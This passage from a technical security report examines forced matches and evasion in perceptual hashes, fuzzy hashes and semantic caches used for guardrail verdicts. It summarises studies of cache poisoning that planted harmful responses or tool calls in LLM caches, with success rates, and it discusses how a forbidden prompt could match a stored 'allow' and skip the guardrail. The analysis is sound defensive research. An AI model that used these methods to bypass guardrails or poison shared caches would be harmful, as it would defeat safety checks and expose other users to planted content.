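With a stricter threshold, the attack on PDQ has to add more visible noise. In one example, it reduced the difference between two photos' codes from 120 bits to 88 after 300 rounds, 38 after 800 and zero after 1,600, but the picture became very noisy. With PhotoDNA, an image could move far below the threshold while losing only a little quality. Noise does not stop a cache from reusing a verdict, because no model processes the image after a hit.

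Attacks on PhotoDNA now take much less computation. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) worked out a mathematical description that gives the same codes as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. Using it, their attacks succeeded in close to 100% of cases and took seconds or minutes on a laptop. Some forced matches had exactly the same code as the target, so no threshold could exclude them.

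Black-box attacks are also improving. Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms*, used a language model to help develop better attack programs. They tested the programs against four hashes, using 30 pairs of ImageNet photos. The programs succeeded at least as often as earlier black-box attacks, with far fewer queries and less visible change to the images.

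The main score combines an attack's success, the number of queries it uses and the visible change to the image, and a lower score means a better attack. Compared with the best starting program, the score fell by 41% for NeuralHash, 38% for PDQ, 34% for pHash and 8% for PhotoDNA. These percentages measure improvement over earlier programs, not how often the attacks succeed.

#### Harmless images that match a planted entry

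An attacker can alter the stored image instead of the new one. *Media Integrity and Authentication* warns that someone could alter an image before it enters a database so that its hash matches that of another person's harmless picture. Prokos and colleagues describe how this could be used for censorship. The planted image really is illegal, so a reviewer would be right to approve it for the database, but the database would then also flag the harmless picture.

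A cache has the same weakness. A guardrail could block a forbidden image, and the cache could then return that "block" verdict for a harmless image with a matching code. Making the guardrail more accurate would not prevent this, because its verdict on the forbidden image was already correct.

### Apple's safeguards

Apple planned to report a user only after a minimum number of matches, a check with a second hash on Apple's servers and a human review. Apple claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account was less than one in a trillion per year.

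#### A minimum number of matches

Apple's engineers put the minimum at about 30 matching images, which protects strongly against accidental matches. Suppose the database holds a million face images, for which Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate a NeuralHash error rate of 0.06%. A user with 10,000 face photos would then have six accidental matches on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of reaching 30 would be about one in 400 billion.

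The protection depends heavily on the size of the photo library. For a user with 20,000 face photos, the chance would rise to about one in 110,000. Errors are also unlikely to be independent, because people often take several similar photos in a row, and if one matches by accident, the others may too.

Requiring a minimum number of matches does much less against deliberate attacks. At the success rate Struppek and colleagues measured, an attacker would need to alter about 33 images to obtain 30 matches. The attacker would still have to get those images into the victim's photo library. Struppek and colleagues also warn that someone could spread such images widely to flood the system with false alarms.

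#### A second hash

The second hash would have rejected images that matched only because of a quirk of NeuralHash, including most images that an attacker had altered to target NeuralHash alone. It ran on Apple's servers, so users could not extract it from their devices.

Checking a second hash would not have stopped an attacker who obtained both hashes and could match both at once. It also would not have removed every accidental match, because two hashes can fail on similar kinds of images. NeuralHash and PhotoDNA both had trouble with faces, even though only NeuralHash uses a neural network.

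*MONET* used a second check for a less sensitive purpose. After finding possible duplicates with pHash, it compared the images again with a learned embedding, partly to correct wrong matches between images with similar layouts.

#### Human review

A reviewer would have seen a reduced copy of each matching photo and could have dismissed a picture of a dog. That should prevent most false reports to the police, including those based on forced matches, but it still lets the reviewer see a private photo. Prokos and colleagues argue that this defeats the purpose of end-to-end encryption, which is meant to hide content even from the provider. They add that governments have placed or recruited spies inside technology companies, so matches could expose users even if the company never reports the matches.

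Apple postponed the plan after strong criticism of its privacy and security, then cancelled it in December 2022. NeuralHash stayed on Apple's devices, and the company has not disclosed what it does there.

A verdict cache could adopt only part of this design. It has to answer each request immediately, so it cannot wait for 30 matches. Having a person or a guardrail review every hit would make the cache pointless. Checking a second hash or embedding is more practical, but it slows lookups, and an attacker may learn to defeat it as well.

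### Errors in deployed systems

Laboratory tests cannot show how often a working system makes mistakes. Some official figures come from the EU, which lets messaging services scan voluntarily for child sexual abuse and requires them to report their errors. The legal basis for this scanning lapsed until the EU restored it in July 2026, and it now applies until April 2028, according to *EU Failure on Child Safety* (2026), a page by the IWF, a British charity that works against images of such abuse.

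The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) collects the companies' figures. Google and Meta reported these error rates:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 18 of 1,576 (1.14%) | 10 of 1,834 (0.54%) | A human reviewer did not confirm a flagged item |
| Meta | 11,600 of 3.6 million (0.32%) | 1,800 of 1.5 million (0.12%) | Meta restored an item or reversed an action against an account |

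Google and Meta counted different things, so their rates are hard to compare, although Google's appear worse. Google's figures cover hash matching and count the items that reviewers rejected. Meta's figures count reversed decisions, so they leave out any mistake that nobody noticed. In 2024, users appealed decisions on about 76,900 items, or 5% of the total, and Meta restored 2.3% of those. Some users with a valid complaint may never have appealed.

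Meta (2025) reports that human reviewers also audit a daily sample of the matches. Its software raises an alert when one group of similar images produces unusually many matches, which can reveal a bad database entry before many users appeal.

Both companies report the share of flags that were wrong, which is usually far higher than the share of innocent images flagged. In 2024, for example, Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items and identified about 26,000 as abuse material. If 1% of those identifications were wrong, the system would have wrongly flagged about 260 items, or one in 37 million processed.

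#### The claim of one error in 50 billion

The European Commission also puts the false-positive rate of some tools at one in 50 billion. Its previous report gave this figure for PhotoDNA. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the figure to a 2019 document by Hany Farid, who helped create PhotoDNA, and found no explanation there of how he calculated it.

The error rate depends on whether you count comparisons or images. In the celebrity photos, PhotoDNA at the stricter threshold made one wrong match in about 20 billion comparisons, which is not far from the claimed rate. But a service compares each new image with its whole database, so with a million stored faces, the same rate per comparison would produce a wrong match for about one new face in 20,000.

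In 2008, Microsoft, Farid and a US child-protection organisation required that PhotoDNA misclassify no more than one image in 50 billion. At that rate, Microsoft's 9.6 billion items would produce an error about once every five years. Microsoft told the Commission that it had too little data to calculate an error rate, but it reported reversing decisions connected with 34 items. The Commission's report does not give the causes of those reversals, so we can't tell from them whether PhotoDNA meets the requirement.

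## Fuzzy hashes for files and spam

A fuzzy hash does for files and text roughly what a perceptual hash does for images. It turns the bytes of an email, a program or a document into a short code, and similar inputs usually get similar codes. In *Security Aspects of Piecewise Hashing in Computer Forensics*, Baier and Breitinger trace the best-known fuzzy hash, ssdeep, to spamsum, a program Andrew Tridgell wrote to recognise emails resembling known spam. Jesse Kornblum adapted spamsum for files in 2006. *Combining AI and AM* (Uhlig, Struppek and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 65% of digital forensics investigators used fuzzy hashes. VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, uses both ssdeep and a newer hash called TLSH.

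### How ssdeep compares two files

A simple way to compare files is to cut them into blocks of 512 bytes and hash each block. But if someone inserts one byte at the start, everything after it shifts and every block changes. In ssdeep, the content itself determines where the cuts fall:

1. The software slides a seven-byte window along the file and computes a number at each position. When the number hits a set value, the current piece ends.
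2. It hashes each piece and keeps only six bits, which it writes as one of 64 characters.
3. It joins the characters into a code. It adjusts how often cuts occur to the size of the file, aiming for about 64 pieces.
4. To compare two codes, it counts the edits needed to turn one into the other and converts the result into a score from 0 to 100. If the codes don't share a run of at least seven characters, the score is 0.

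Adding a word to a text usually changes only a character or two of its fuzzy hash, because the rest of the text is still cut at the same points. Users often count any similarity score above 0 between two hashes as a match.

A simplified version can be worked by hand. It ends a piece after every letter "e" and records the last digit of each piece's letter count. If a student asks the language school's chatbot to translate "The museum opens at nine and the guide speaks Spanish.", the pieces are "The", "muse", "um ope", "ns at nine", "and the", "guide", "spe" and "aks Spanish", so the code is 34586530. Two codes match if they share a run of four digits, whereas ssdeep requires a run of seven characters.

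| New sentence | Code | Longest shared run | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opens daily at nine and the guide speaks Spanish. | 34536530 | 4 | Yes |
| The museum closes at nine and the guide speaks Spanish. | 34776530 | 4 | Yes |
| Doors open at nine and tours are in Spanish. | 8719 | 1 | No |

The last sentence means nearly the same as the original but fails to match. The second sentence matches although it reverses what happens at nine. A hash of bytes doesn't capture meaning, so it can miss text that means the same thing and match text that means something different.

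### TLSH and sdhash

TLSH, from the security company Trend Micro, slides a five-byte window along the input instead of cutting the file into pieces. At each position, it picks out six combinations of three bytes, including some with gaps between the bytes. A small hash function assigns each combination to one of 128 buckets, and TLSH counts how many land in each.

TLSH then ranks the buckets by their counts and uses two bits to record which quarter of the ranking each bucket falls in. To the resulting 256 bits, it adds three bytes containing a checksum and information about the file's length and the spread of the counts. The developers chose combinations with gaps because these made the hash harder to attack, according to their site, TLSH (2021).

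TLSH reports the distance between two inputs. A distance of 0 means that they are almost identical, and there is no upper limit. An operator can therefore always loosen a TLSH threshold further, whereas an ssdeep threshold can't go below a similarity score of 0.

An older hash, sdhash, picks out unusual 64-byte sequences and estimates how many of them two files share.

### SimHash and MinHash

SimHash and MinHash also compare texts by their wording. Both start by splitting a text into small parts, such as words or short runs of characters.

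MinHash estimates how much two sets of parts overlap:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the two sets, the top of the fraction is the number of parts they share, and the bottom is the number of distinct parts across both. Comparing full sets is slow for long texts, so the software puts every part through a hash function and keeps only the smallest result for each text. The chance that two texts have the same smallest result equals J. Repeating this with 64 hash functions gives 64 numbers per text, and the share that match between the two texts estimates J.

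SimHash turns each part of a text into a number of, say, 64 bits. It then sets each bit of the final code to the value that most of these numbers have in that position. Texts with many parts in common have similar counts of ones and zeros in each position, so their codes differ in few bits.

The table below shows the results for the museum sentences, with each different word as one part. The last column gives the average number of differing bits in a 64-bit code.

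| Change to the original | Shared words | J | SimHash distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Daily" added | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | About 8 bits |
| "Opens" changed to "closes" | 8 of 10 | 0.80 | About 9 bits |
| Sentence reworded | 4 of 14 | 0.29 | About 22 bits |

A threshold loose enough to accept the reworded sentence would also accept the one with the reversed meaning. MinHash allows a tighter threshold that excludes "closes" and keeps "daily", but the gap between the two is small. With SimHash, a one-bit difference could be due to chance.

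### Detection and false matches

The 2013 paper that introduced TLSH reports measurements of how the threshold affects the hash's results on files. Magonia, which offers a malware-detection tool based on TLSH, reproduces the figures.

| TLSH distance below | Similar files found | Unrelated pairs matched |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 32.2% | 0.002% |
| 40 | 49.6% | 0.07% |
| 50 | 65.3% | 0.52% |
| 60 | 76.0% | 1.09% |
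| 100 | 94.5% | 6.43% |
| 150 | 98.1% | 24.33% |

The right-hand column gives the rate per comparison. If a cache held 10,000 verdicts under TLSH codes with these error rates, an unrelated input would have about an 18% chance of matching at least one entry at the strictest threshold. TLSH also misses two-thirds of similar files at that threshold. At a threshold of 40, an unrelated input would match seven entries on average.

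Tan (2021), in *BCD*, compared ssdeep, TLSH, SimHash and MinHash on functions, the small units that make up a program, from versions of the Mirai malware built for nine types of processor. Of 893,116 pairs of functions, Tan counted the 3,473 that shared a name as true matches. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of true matches found and the second is the share of other pairs wrongly matched.

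| Threshold | MinHash | SimHash | ssdeep | TLSH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 79.1%, 6.6% | 51.6%, 4.9% | 62.5%, 5.0% | 47.9%, 4.7% |
| Medium | 53.3%, 1.1% | 35.6%, 1.3% | 37.1%, 1.1% | 36.0%, 1.6% |
| Strict | 20.0%, 0.1% | 17.4%, 0.1% | 16.5%, 0.1% | 22.4%, 0.1% |

MinHash did best at the loose and medium settings, but at the medium setting it still returned about 9,800 false matches and only about 1,850 true ones, because true matches were rare. Some of the false matches may have been similar functions with different names.

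At a distance of 50, TLSH found only 32% of the true matches here, compared with 65% in its developers' own test, and its false-match rate was slightly higher. An operator therefore can't take a threshold from one kind of data and expect the same results on another. Tan tested program code, so neither set of figures predicts how well these methods would handle short messages in ordinary language.

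In *Bytewise approximate matching*, Jakobs, Mahr and colleagues (2025) evaluated ssdeep, sdhash, TLSH and a fourth hash on executable files. They repeated an earlier warning that people often use such tools for tasks on which nobody has systematically tested them.

#### When inputs share standard parts

Executable files are difficult for fuzzy hashes because unrelated programs share standard components. *Using Randomization to Attack Similarity Digests* (Oliver, Forman and Cheng, 2014) compared 1,975 Linux programs with one another, about 1.95 million pairs in all. At TLSH's recommended threshold of 100, 35,733 pairs matched, many of them without good reason. Pairs near the cut-off were very likely to be related only after the researchers lowered the threshold to about 52, which left 2,130 matches.

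Guardrail inputs can have the same problem, because most of the text may be shared instructions, as at Uber. A fuzzy hash of the whole input would then make almost any two requests look similar, so the operator would have to hash only the part that varies.

### How easily altered files escape a match

Spammers were evading these hashes before researchers measured the evasion. They commonly write from a template and add random content to each message. Oliver and colleagues collected 911 spam images that senders had altered to avoid detection, for instance by rotating or stretching them, and computed TLSH, sdhash and ssdeep hashes from the uncompressed image data. Match rates varied widely between campaigns. All three hashes matched every pair in one group of 11 images, but in the largest group, which had 389 images, TLSH matched 1.2% of pairs, sdhash 2.8% and ssdeep 0.6%.

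#### The 70-byte figure for ssdeep

Azarafrooz and Brock (2019) state in *Fuzzy Hashing as Perturbation-Consistent Adversarial Kernel Embedding* that ssdeep always gives a score of 0 if more than 70 bytes of a file have changed. They credit the figure to a 2011 thesis by Breitinger.

This is a plausible rule of thumb for changes scattered at random. If a file had 64 pieces of equal length, 70 random changes would leave seven neighbouring pieces untouched less than 2% of the time. Real pieces vary in length, so a match would survive somewhat more often. A match could also survive more than 70 changed bytes if they all fell in one paragraph of a long document, because most of the code would stay the same.

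A file with fewer than 70 changed bytes may also fail to match. In *Bringing order to approximate matching*, Martín-Pérez, Rodríguez and Breitinger (2021) calculate that nine well-placed changes can bring the score to 0. Baier and Breitinger had demonstrated this in 2011 by making nine single-character changes that a reader would hardly notice to a text file of 45,582 bytes. ssdeep no longer reported a match, and they concluded that it doesn't withstand an active adversary.

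This weakness is still easy to overlook. In *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means*, Thein, Pitropakis and colleagues (2025) write that an attacker must change large parts of a file before its ssdeep score drops significantly. They tested how well hashes group malware into families and left deliberate evasion to future work.

#### Evasion rates by file size

Oliver and colleagues also attacked the three hashes using 500 text files and web pages. Their program could compute the score after every edit and had up to 500 rounds to break the match. The table shows how often it succeeded.

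| File size in bytes | ssdeep | sdhash | TLSH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 20.6% |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 100% | 100% | 12.7% |
| 20,000 to 40,000 | 100% | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| 40,000 to 80,000 | 100% | 32.9% | 0% |
| Over 80,000 | 96.9% | 0% | 0% |

Escaping ssdeep took about 10 rounds or fewer on average. Escaping TLSH did not always work, and took about 80 rounds on average when it did. Small files were the easiest to get past sdhash and TLSH, which matters for prompts because most are far shorter than 10,000 bytes. However, the program did nothing to preserve meaning. It changed about a third of the words on average in the smallest files, so some of the altered files may have been useless as copies.

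In another test, the researchers altered 500 web pages without changing their appearance or behaviour. TLSH still recognised 291 of them (58%), sdhash 16 (3%) and ssdeep 11 (2%).

Oliver and colleagues worked for Trend Micro, so they were comparing their employer's hash with its rivals. Their conclusion that TLSH is more robust also needs qualifying, because Fuchs, Nagy and Buttyán later published a working attack on it in *A Practical Attack on the TLSH Similarity Digest Scheme* (2023).

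### Forced matches

Forced matches matter more to a verdict cache than evasion does, and fuzzy hashes allow them too.

Martín-Pérez and colleagues reviewed 13 algorithms published between 2002 and 2019, assuming that the attacker understands how each one works. They group the attacks by effect. An attacker may lower the similarity between two related files, create similarity between unrelated ones, prevent the software from computing a code, or prevent it from comparing two codes. If a cache treats a failed computation or comparison as a miss, only an attack that creates similarity between unrelated files can make it return a wrong verdict.

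The review reports that Baier and Breitinger could make an image file match any chosen ssdeep code. This is possible because ssdeep limits the number of pieces, so part of a file can affect the code far more than the rest. With sdhash, some bytes don't affect the code at all, and up to 20% of a file can change without altering it. Even a perfect score therefore doesn't show that two files are identical. If that 20% contained the content that broke the policy, the cache would return the verdict for the harmless version.

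Despite this risk, *Smart Whitelisting Using Locality Sensitive Hashing*, by Oliver and Pryde, describes using TLSH to extend allowlists (lists of files known to be safe). An error in an allowlist can let malware through, and reusing an "allow" verdict for near-duplicate prompts carries the same kind of risk.

### What carries over to prompts

Many prompts are too short for these methods. According to the TLSH documentation, an input needs at least 50 bytes and enough variety, and a more conservative setting requires 256 bytes. The museum sentence has 54 bytes and qualifies, but its reworded version has 44 and "Hello world" has 11, so neither gets a code. The minimum for sdhash is 512 bytes.

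Small edits have large effects on texts just above the minimum length. TLSH spreads the museum sentence's 300 three-byte combinations over 128 buckets. One letter can belong to 18 of those combinations, so changing it can affect 6% of the counts. In a file of 10,000 bytes, the same edit would affect 0.03%.

In short texts, ssdeep cuts a piece about every three bytes, so seven shared pieces can total as little as about 21 bytes. The instruction "Translate this sentence into Spanish" is 36 bytes long, so two requests that begin with it could match on those words alone.

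Besides length, rewording is also a problem for fuzzy hashes. A student can ask for the same translation in many ways that share few bytes. Someone trying to avoid a blocklist can also reword a request, which takes less skill than altering a program without breaking it. Embeddings recognise many of these variants but bring other risks.

Fuzzy hashes work better on long inputs. If many users paste the same contract into a chatbot with different names at the top, a fuzzy hash can recognise the copies. It is also quick to compute. In Baier and Breitinger's tests, the sliding window took about 2.3 seconds to process 100 MiB, or about 0.02 milliseconds per 1,000-byte message. Searching a large collection for near matches takes additional time. The developers of TLSH state that search time grows only slowly with the number of entries, but *Trie Correcting TLSH scalability claims for large dataset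 malware forensics* (2025) disputes how well their method scales.

But a long text can hide a short passage that changes the verdict. Uhlig and colleagues placed known fragments in JavaScript files and tested whether software could tell which files contained one. TLSH and ssdeep were right 50% of the time, while a neural network trained to recognise the fragments from the files' fuzzy hashes was right 93% of the time. If someone adds a forbidden paragraph to a long contract, a blocklist that compares whole documents could miss it, and a cache could return the "allow" stored for the original.

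*Half-Moon Cookie* (Zhang, Chakraborti and Reiter, 2026) describes a system for email attachments that uses similarity only to block files. The sender's software first checks a file for similarity to entries on a blocklist. If nothing on the list is close, the server stores a token for the file. The recipient's software later confirms that the token is still there, which is much faster than repeating the check, and the server can revoke the token if the file turns out to be malicious. A false match with the blocklist can block a harmless attachment, but a file doesn't get through just because it resembles a safe one, since the recipient's software checks for that file's own token.

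## Semantic caches: forced matches between different prompts

A semantic cache compares embeddings instead of bytes, so it can recognise many reworded requests. But an attacker can write a prompt whose embedding is close to that of a stored prompt, even though the two mean different things.

### How two prompts match

Most semantic caches use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings:

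sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

To compute a · b, the software multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. If each embedding is drawn as an arrow, |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. Two arrows that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and two at right angles have a similarity of 0.

The embeddings in AWS's response cache have 1,024 numbers each. Suppose they had only two, and three prompts at the language school got these values:

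| Prompt | Embedding |
|---|---|
| How do you say hello in Spanish? | (3, 4) |
| How do you say hello? | (4, 3) |
| How do you say hello in French? | (5, 0) |

Each arrow has length 5, so the similarity of the first two prompts is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.96. The second and third score 0.80, and the first and third score 0.60. At a threshold of 0.8, "How do you say hello?" matches both of the others, although they don't match each other. A student who types it could get the Spanish or the French answer, depending on what the cache already holds. This can't happen with exact keys, because two prompts that share a key with a third also share it with each other.

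Wu, Wang and colleagues describe GPTCache's two-step search in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*. GPTCache first finds the five stored prompts whose embeddings are closest to the new prompt's. A second, slower model then scores those five, and GPTCache returns the response stored with the highest-scoring prompt if its score reaches the threshold. The semantic caches of AWS, Azure and Alibaba use one embedding model for both steps.

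Semantic KV caches, which share a model's intermediate computation between similar prompts, often use a different matching rule. Zhang and colleagues describe a version that divides the embedding space with random planes. Each plane contributes one bit, which records which side of the plane an embedding is on, and two prompts match if all their bits agree. The comparison is exact, but the code formed by these bits is so coarse that many different prompts share it.

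### What a threshold of 0.8 means

Wu and colleagues report default or recommended thresholds of 0.8 for GPTCache and Azure and 0.75 for AWS. Alibaba has no default, so they used 0.8 there too.

Default and sample thresholds give operators little guidance. Zhang and colleagues give GPTCache's default as 0.7. AWS's *Build a read-through semantic cache with Amazon OpenSearch Serverless and Amazon Bedrock* uses 0.75 in one experiment, but operators can choose their own value. The sample code for AWS's ElastiCache uses 0.8. The sample policy in Microsoft's *Get cached responses of Azure OpenAI API requests* sets a "score-threshold" of 0.05, which appears to be a maximum distance between prompts rather than a minimum similarity.

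The same threshold can also be strict for one embedding model and loose for another. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, a follow-up partly by the same researchers. They wrote 800 prompts that each resembled an ordinary question but asked for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.90, 67% of these prompts matched the question they resembled when the embedding model was MiniLM, 96% when it was E5 and 99% when it was GTE.

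At a threshold of 0.90, only 15.8% of the hits with E5 were valid on the ordinary chatbot prompts from AWS's test. With its own Titan embeddings, AWS found that 92.3% of reused answers were right at the same threshold. Part of the gap arises because AWS judged the answers, while the follow-up relied on the collection's groups of equivalent prompts. But an operator who copied a threshold from one embedding model to another could still get far more false hits than expected.

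AWS advises choosing the threshold according to how serious a mistake would be. It suggests a loose threshold for a travel company's chatbot and a tight one for a tool that turns employees' questions into database commands. A guardrail is closer to the database tool.

### Semantic keys as fuzzy hashes

Zhang and colleagues treat a semantic key as a fuzzy hash, which lacks the avalanche effect because a whole region of prompts leads to the same stored entry. This explains what an attacker could exploit, but not how easily the attacker could make two unrelated prompts match. An ideal semantic key would also lack the avalanche effect, but would match only prompts that can share an answer. Real embeddings fall short of this ideal, and measuring by how much requires experiments.

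A stored answer can be wrong even when two questions match perfectly. In an example from the follow-up, two users ask for the tallest mountain in the Alps, and the cache holds the Matterhorn as the answer, although the tallest is Mont Blanc.

#### A bound from counting

If h is the share of queries that match a cache entry and r is the share that could correctly reuse it, Zhang and colleagues prove that at least 1 − r/h of the entry's hits are wrong. For example, suppose h is 0.40 and r is 0.30. Out of 1,000 queries, 400 match the entry but at most 300 could correctly reuse it, so at least 100 of the 400 hits (25%) are wrong.

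The proof uses only this counting, so it would hold for any way of matching prompts, and it doesn't measure how difficult an attack is. If a planted response is wrong for everyone, r is 0, and the bound correctly implies that all hits are wrong. But it doesn't show how many users would get that response.

When h is at most r, the bound is zero or negative and therefore uninformative. If the entry in the example matched only 200 of the 1,000 queries, all 200 hits could be right or wrong.

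This makes the bound much less useful for "allow" verdicts than for "block" verdicts. Suppose 98% of prompts are harmless. A stored "allow" is then right for 98% of prompts, so the bound implies errors only if the entry matches more than 98% of them. Below that level, the bound is consistent with zero errors even if forbidden prompts match the entry every day. A stored "block" is right for at most 2% of prompts, so if it matches 3%, at least a third of its hits are wrong.

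### Attacks on stored responses

Zhang et al. and Wu et al. studied the same kind of attack. The attacker can't edit the cache directly, but can use the service as an ordinary customer and get it to store a harmful or false response. When another user later asks an innocent question that the cache matches to the attacker's prompt, the cache returns the stored response.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the attacker could send prompts, read the replies and measure how long they took, but couldn't see the embedding model or the threshold. The researchers took 50 ordinary questions from the public collection Natural Questions and the harmful prompts from a set of 4,185 malicious instructions. In the laboratory, the cache used the public embedding model E5 with a threshold of 0.8, and the attacker prepared the prompts on a different public model, BGE.

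One version of the attack, which had more access to the target, achieved hit rates of 86.9% in GPTCache and 85.8% in a semantic KV cache. A second version, which made far fewer requests to the target, reached 83.1% and 80.4%. Without an attack, the hit rate was zero. Hit rates varied little with the language model behind the cache, ranging from 81.0% to 84.6% across five models.

Wu and colleagues ran 500 trials for each case. In each trial, they picked a random target question and filled the cache with 1,000 other random questions. On the cloud services, the attacker again had black-box access, and entries expired after 10 seconds. The researchers set up their own applications on these services, so the tests affected no real customers.

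| Cache | Threshold used by Wu and colleagues | Hit rate, Zhang and colleagues | Success rate, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTCache | 0.8 | 83–87% | 88% |
| AWS | 0.75 | 78–81% | 82% |
| Azure | 0.8 | 87–88% | 89% |
| Alibaba | 0.8 | Not tested | 87% |

The last two columns measure different things. A hit means that the prompts matched, but Wu and colleagues counted a success only if the returned output conveyed the attacker's message. The language model did not always follow the malicious instruction in Zhang and colleagues' attack on GPTCache, so by a similar standard the attack succeeded 77% to 81% of the time.

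The small differences between services mean little. If each of Zhang and colleagues' 50 questions counts as one test, a rate near 83% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Wu and colleagues' larger samples reduce this to about 3 points, but their results varied with prompt type, from 76% to 87% on AWS. Their GPTCache figure appears to combine black-box and white-box tests, and the black-box tests alone averaged about 85%.

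#### When the attacker prepares on the wrong model

An attacker who doesn't know which embedding model a cache uses has to prepare prompts on another model and hope that they still match. Zhang and colleagues measured the hit rate for each combination of four public models.

| Cache's model | Attacker prepares on BGE | Attacker prepares on E5 | Attacker prepares on GTE | Attacker prepares on MiniLM |
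|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 93% | 82% | 53% | 50% |
| E5 | 87% | 94% | 58% | 54% |
| GTE | 56% | 60% | 92% | 79% |
| MiniLM | 51% | 56% | 80% | 93% |

When the models differed, hit rates ranged from 50% to 87%, with an average of about 64%. The highest rate came from preparing on BGE and attacking E5, the same pair used in the main laboratory test. The laboratory results of 80% to 87% are therefore close to the best case for an attacker who guesses the wrong model. Keeping the model secret reduces forced matches but does not prevent them.

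*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker transfer for another kind of planted prompt, which first asked for a genuine answer and then for malicious content. Prompts prepared on BGE matched 23% to 65% of the time on other model families.

#### Repeat tests

Liang and colleagues also repeated the two original attacks with 500 samples each, giving the attacker white-box access to the embedding model. In Zhang and colleagues' attack, the language model produced the intended response to 95% of the prompts, and 79% to 80% of those prompts matched the target question. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of about 75%. In the version of Wu and colleagues' attack that Liang and colleagues chose, the two rates were about 73% and 82% to 95%, which gives an overall success rate of 61% to 69%.

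In a follow-up, Zhang and colleagues measured higher success rates at a threshold of 0.90. Their own attack succeeded 91.6% of the time and Wu and colleagues' attack succeeded 80.2% of the time, with 798 entries for each. These tests used E5, for which 0.90 is a loose threshold.

#### How far and how long a planted response spreads

A planted response can also reach users who paraphrase the attacker's target question. Wu and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases of each of 20 target questions. When the attacker had black-box access, the cache returned the planted response for 95.7% of the paraphrases on average. The rate was only 70.0% with white-box access, because the attacker had fitted the prompt more closely to the exact target question.

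If the cache already holds a genuine question closer to the user's than the planted one, it returns the genuine entry instead. The attack therefore became less successful as the stored questions became more similar to the target. Varying the number of stored questions from none to 5,000 made little difference.

How long a planted response lasts depends on the cache's settings. If entries expire after 10 seconds, an attacker would have to replant the response 8,640 times a day to keep it in place. AWS's ElastiCache guide suggests keeping entries for about 23 hours if the underlying information changes daily, so one planted response could last most of a day. GPTCache holds 1,000 entries by default and removes the oldest first. Wu and colleagues simulated 500 users sending a total of about two requests per second. At that rate, a planted entry would survive in a 1,000-entry cache for at least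 eight minutes.

A wrong response can do more damage when software acts on it. Zhang and colleagues tested an AI agent whose cache stored tool calls and their results. Under attack, 90.6% of lookups returned the planted entry, and the agent chose the correct tool 8.7% of the time, down from 93.2%. In a separate demonstration, a user asked a financial agent about market news, and a cached instruction caused the agent to sell 5,000 shares.

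Wu and colleagues reported their results to the companies. Alibaba confirmed the risk and agreed to add a warning to its documentation, while AWS and Azure were still investigating when the paper appeared.

### How much a stricter threshold helps

Wu and colleagues ran 500 attempts at each threshold setting in GPTCache and found that the success rate stayed stable until the threshold passed 0.95, then dropped sharply. This is surprising because their black-box prompts for the same collection of questions had average scores of only 0.82 to 0.93 on the measure the threshold applies to, so a threshold of 0.95 should already have stopped many of them.

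Zhang and colleagues saw a gradual decline in their own attack's hit rate as they raised the threshold from 0.75 to 0.90.

A threshold above 0.95 would lose much of the cache's benefit. In AWS's test, the hit rate fell from 90.3% at a threshold of 0.75 to 56.0% at 0.95. AWS used a different embedding model, so the attack might weaken at a different threshold on AWS's scale.

The follow-up avoids this problem by measuring strictness as the share of valid matches the cache rejects. The researchers raised the threshold until the cache reached a chosen share, then counted how many planted entries it also rejected. The last column covers their newer attack, in which each prompt is about as long as an ordinary question and asks for a wrong answer.

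| Valid matches lost | Zhang and colleagues' attack blocked | Wu and colleagues' attack blocked | Newer attack blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57% | 6% | 7% |
| 2% | 81% | 19% | 12% |
| 5% | 96% | 37% | 24% |
| 10% | 99.6% | 63% | 44% |

A stricter threshold works well against the first attack, whose prompts contain an unrelated instruction. A threshold that rejected 5% of valid matches reduced that attack's success rate from 91.6% to 4.1%. The other two attacks use prompts that read more like the target question, so many score as high as genuine paraphrases. With the same share of valid matches rejected, the success rate of Wu and colleagues' attack fell only from 80.2% to 48.6%.

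Even without a stricter threshold, the newer attack succeeded only 30% of the time. 96% of its prompts matched, but it was difficult to get the language model to give the wrong answer in the first place.

### What changes when the cache stores verdicts

All these studies tested attacks on stored responses, so their success rates do not directly measure the risk to a verdict cache. A forced match could cause two kinds of wrong verdict, and an attack that causes either kind would differ in important ways from the published ones.

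#### A forbidden prompt that matches a stored "allow"

Suppose the language school's guardrail uses a semantic cache that holds an "allow" for "How do you say hello in Spanish?" If a forbidden prompt matches that entry, the cache returns "allow" and the guardrail never checks the prompt.

In the published attacks, the altered prompt is cached first and an ordinary question arrives later. Here the order is reversed. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on order, so the published hit rates are still evidence that such matches are possible. Those rates also come from prompts with real malicious instructions, not meaningless text.

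This case would be easier for an attacker in one respect, because any stored "allow" would do, whereas the researchers had to match one particular question. The attack also doesn't depend on other users. Separate caches for each user would prevent anyone from planting a response for someone else, but an attacker's own harmless prompts would still leave "allow" verdicts to match.

It would be harder in another respect. After a hit in a response cache, the user gets the stored text and no model runs. After a hit on an "allow", the main model still has to process the altered prompt, and it may refuse. A separate check may also catch a harmful answer. In Zhang and colleagues' laboratory tests, the malicious instruction worked in 93% to 97% of the cases where the prompts matched, but the tests used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A model with stronger safety training would probably refuse more often.

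#### Harmless prompts that match a stored "block"

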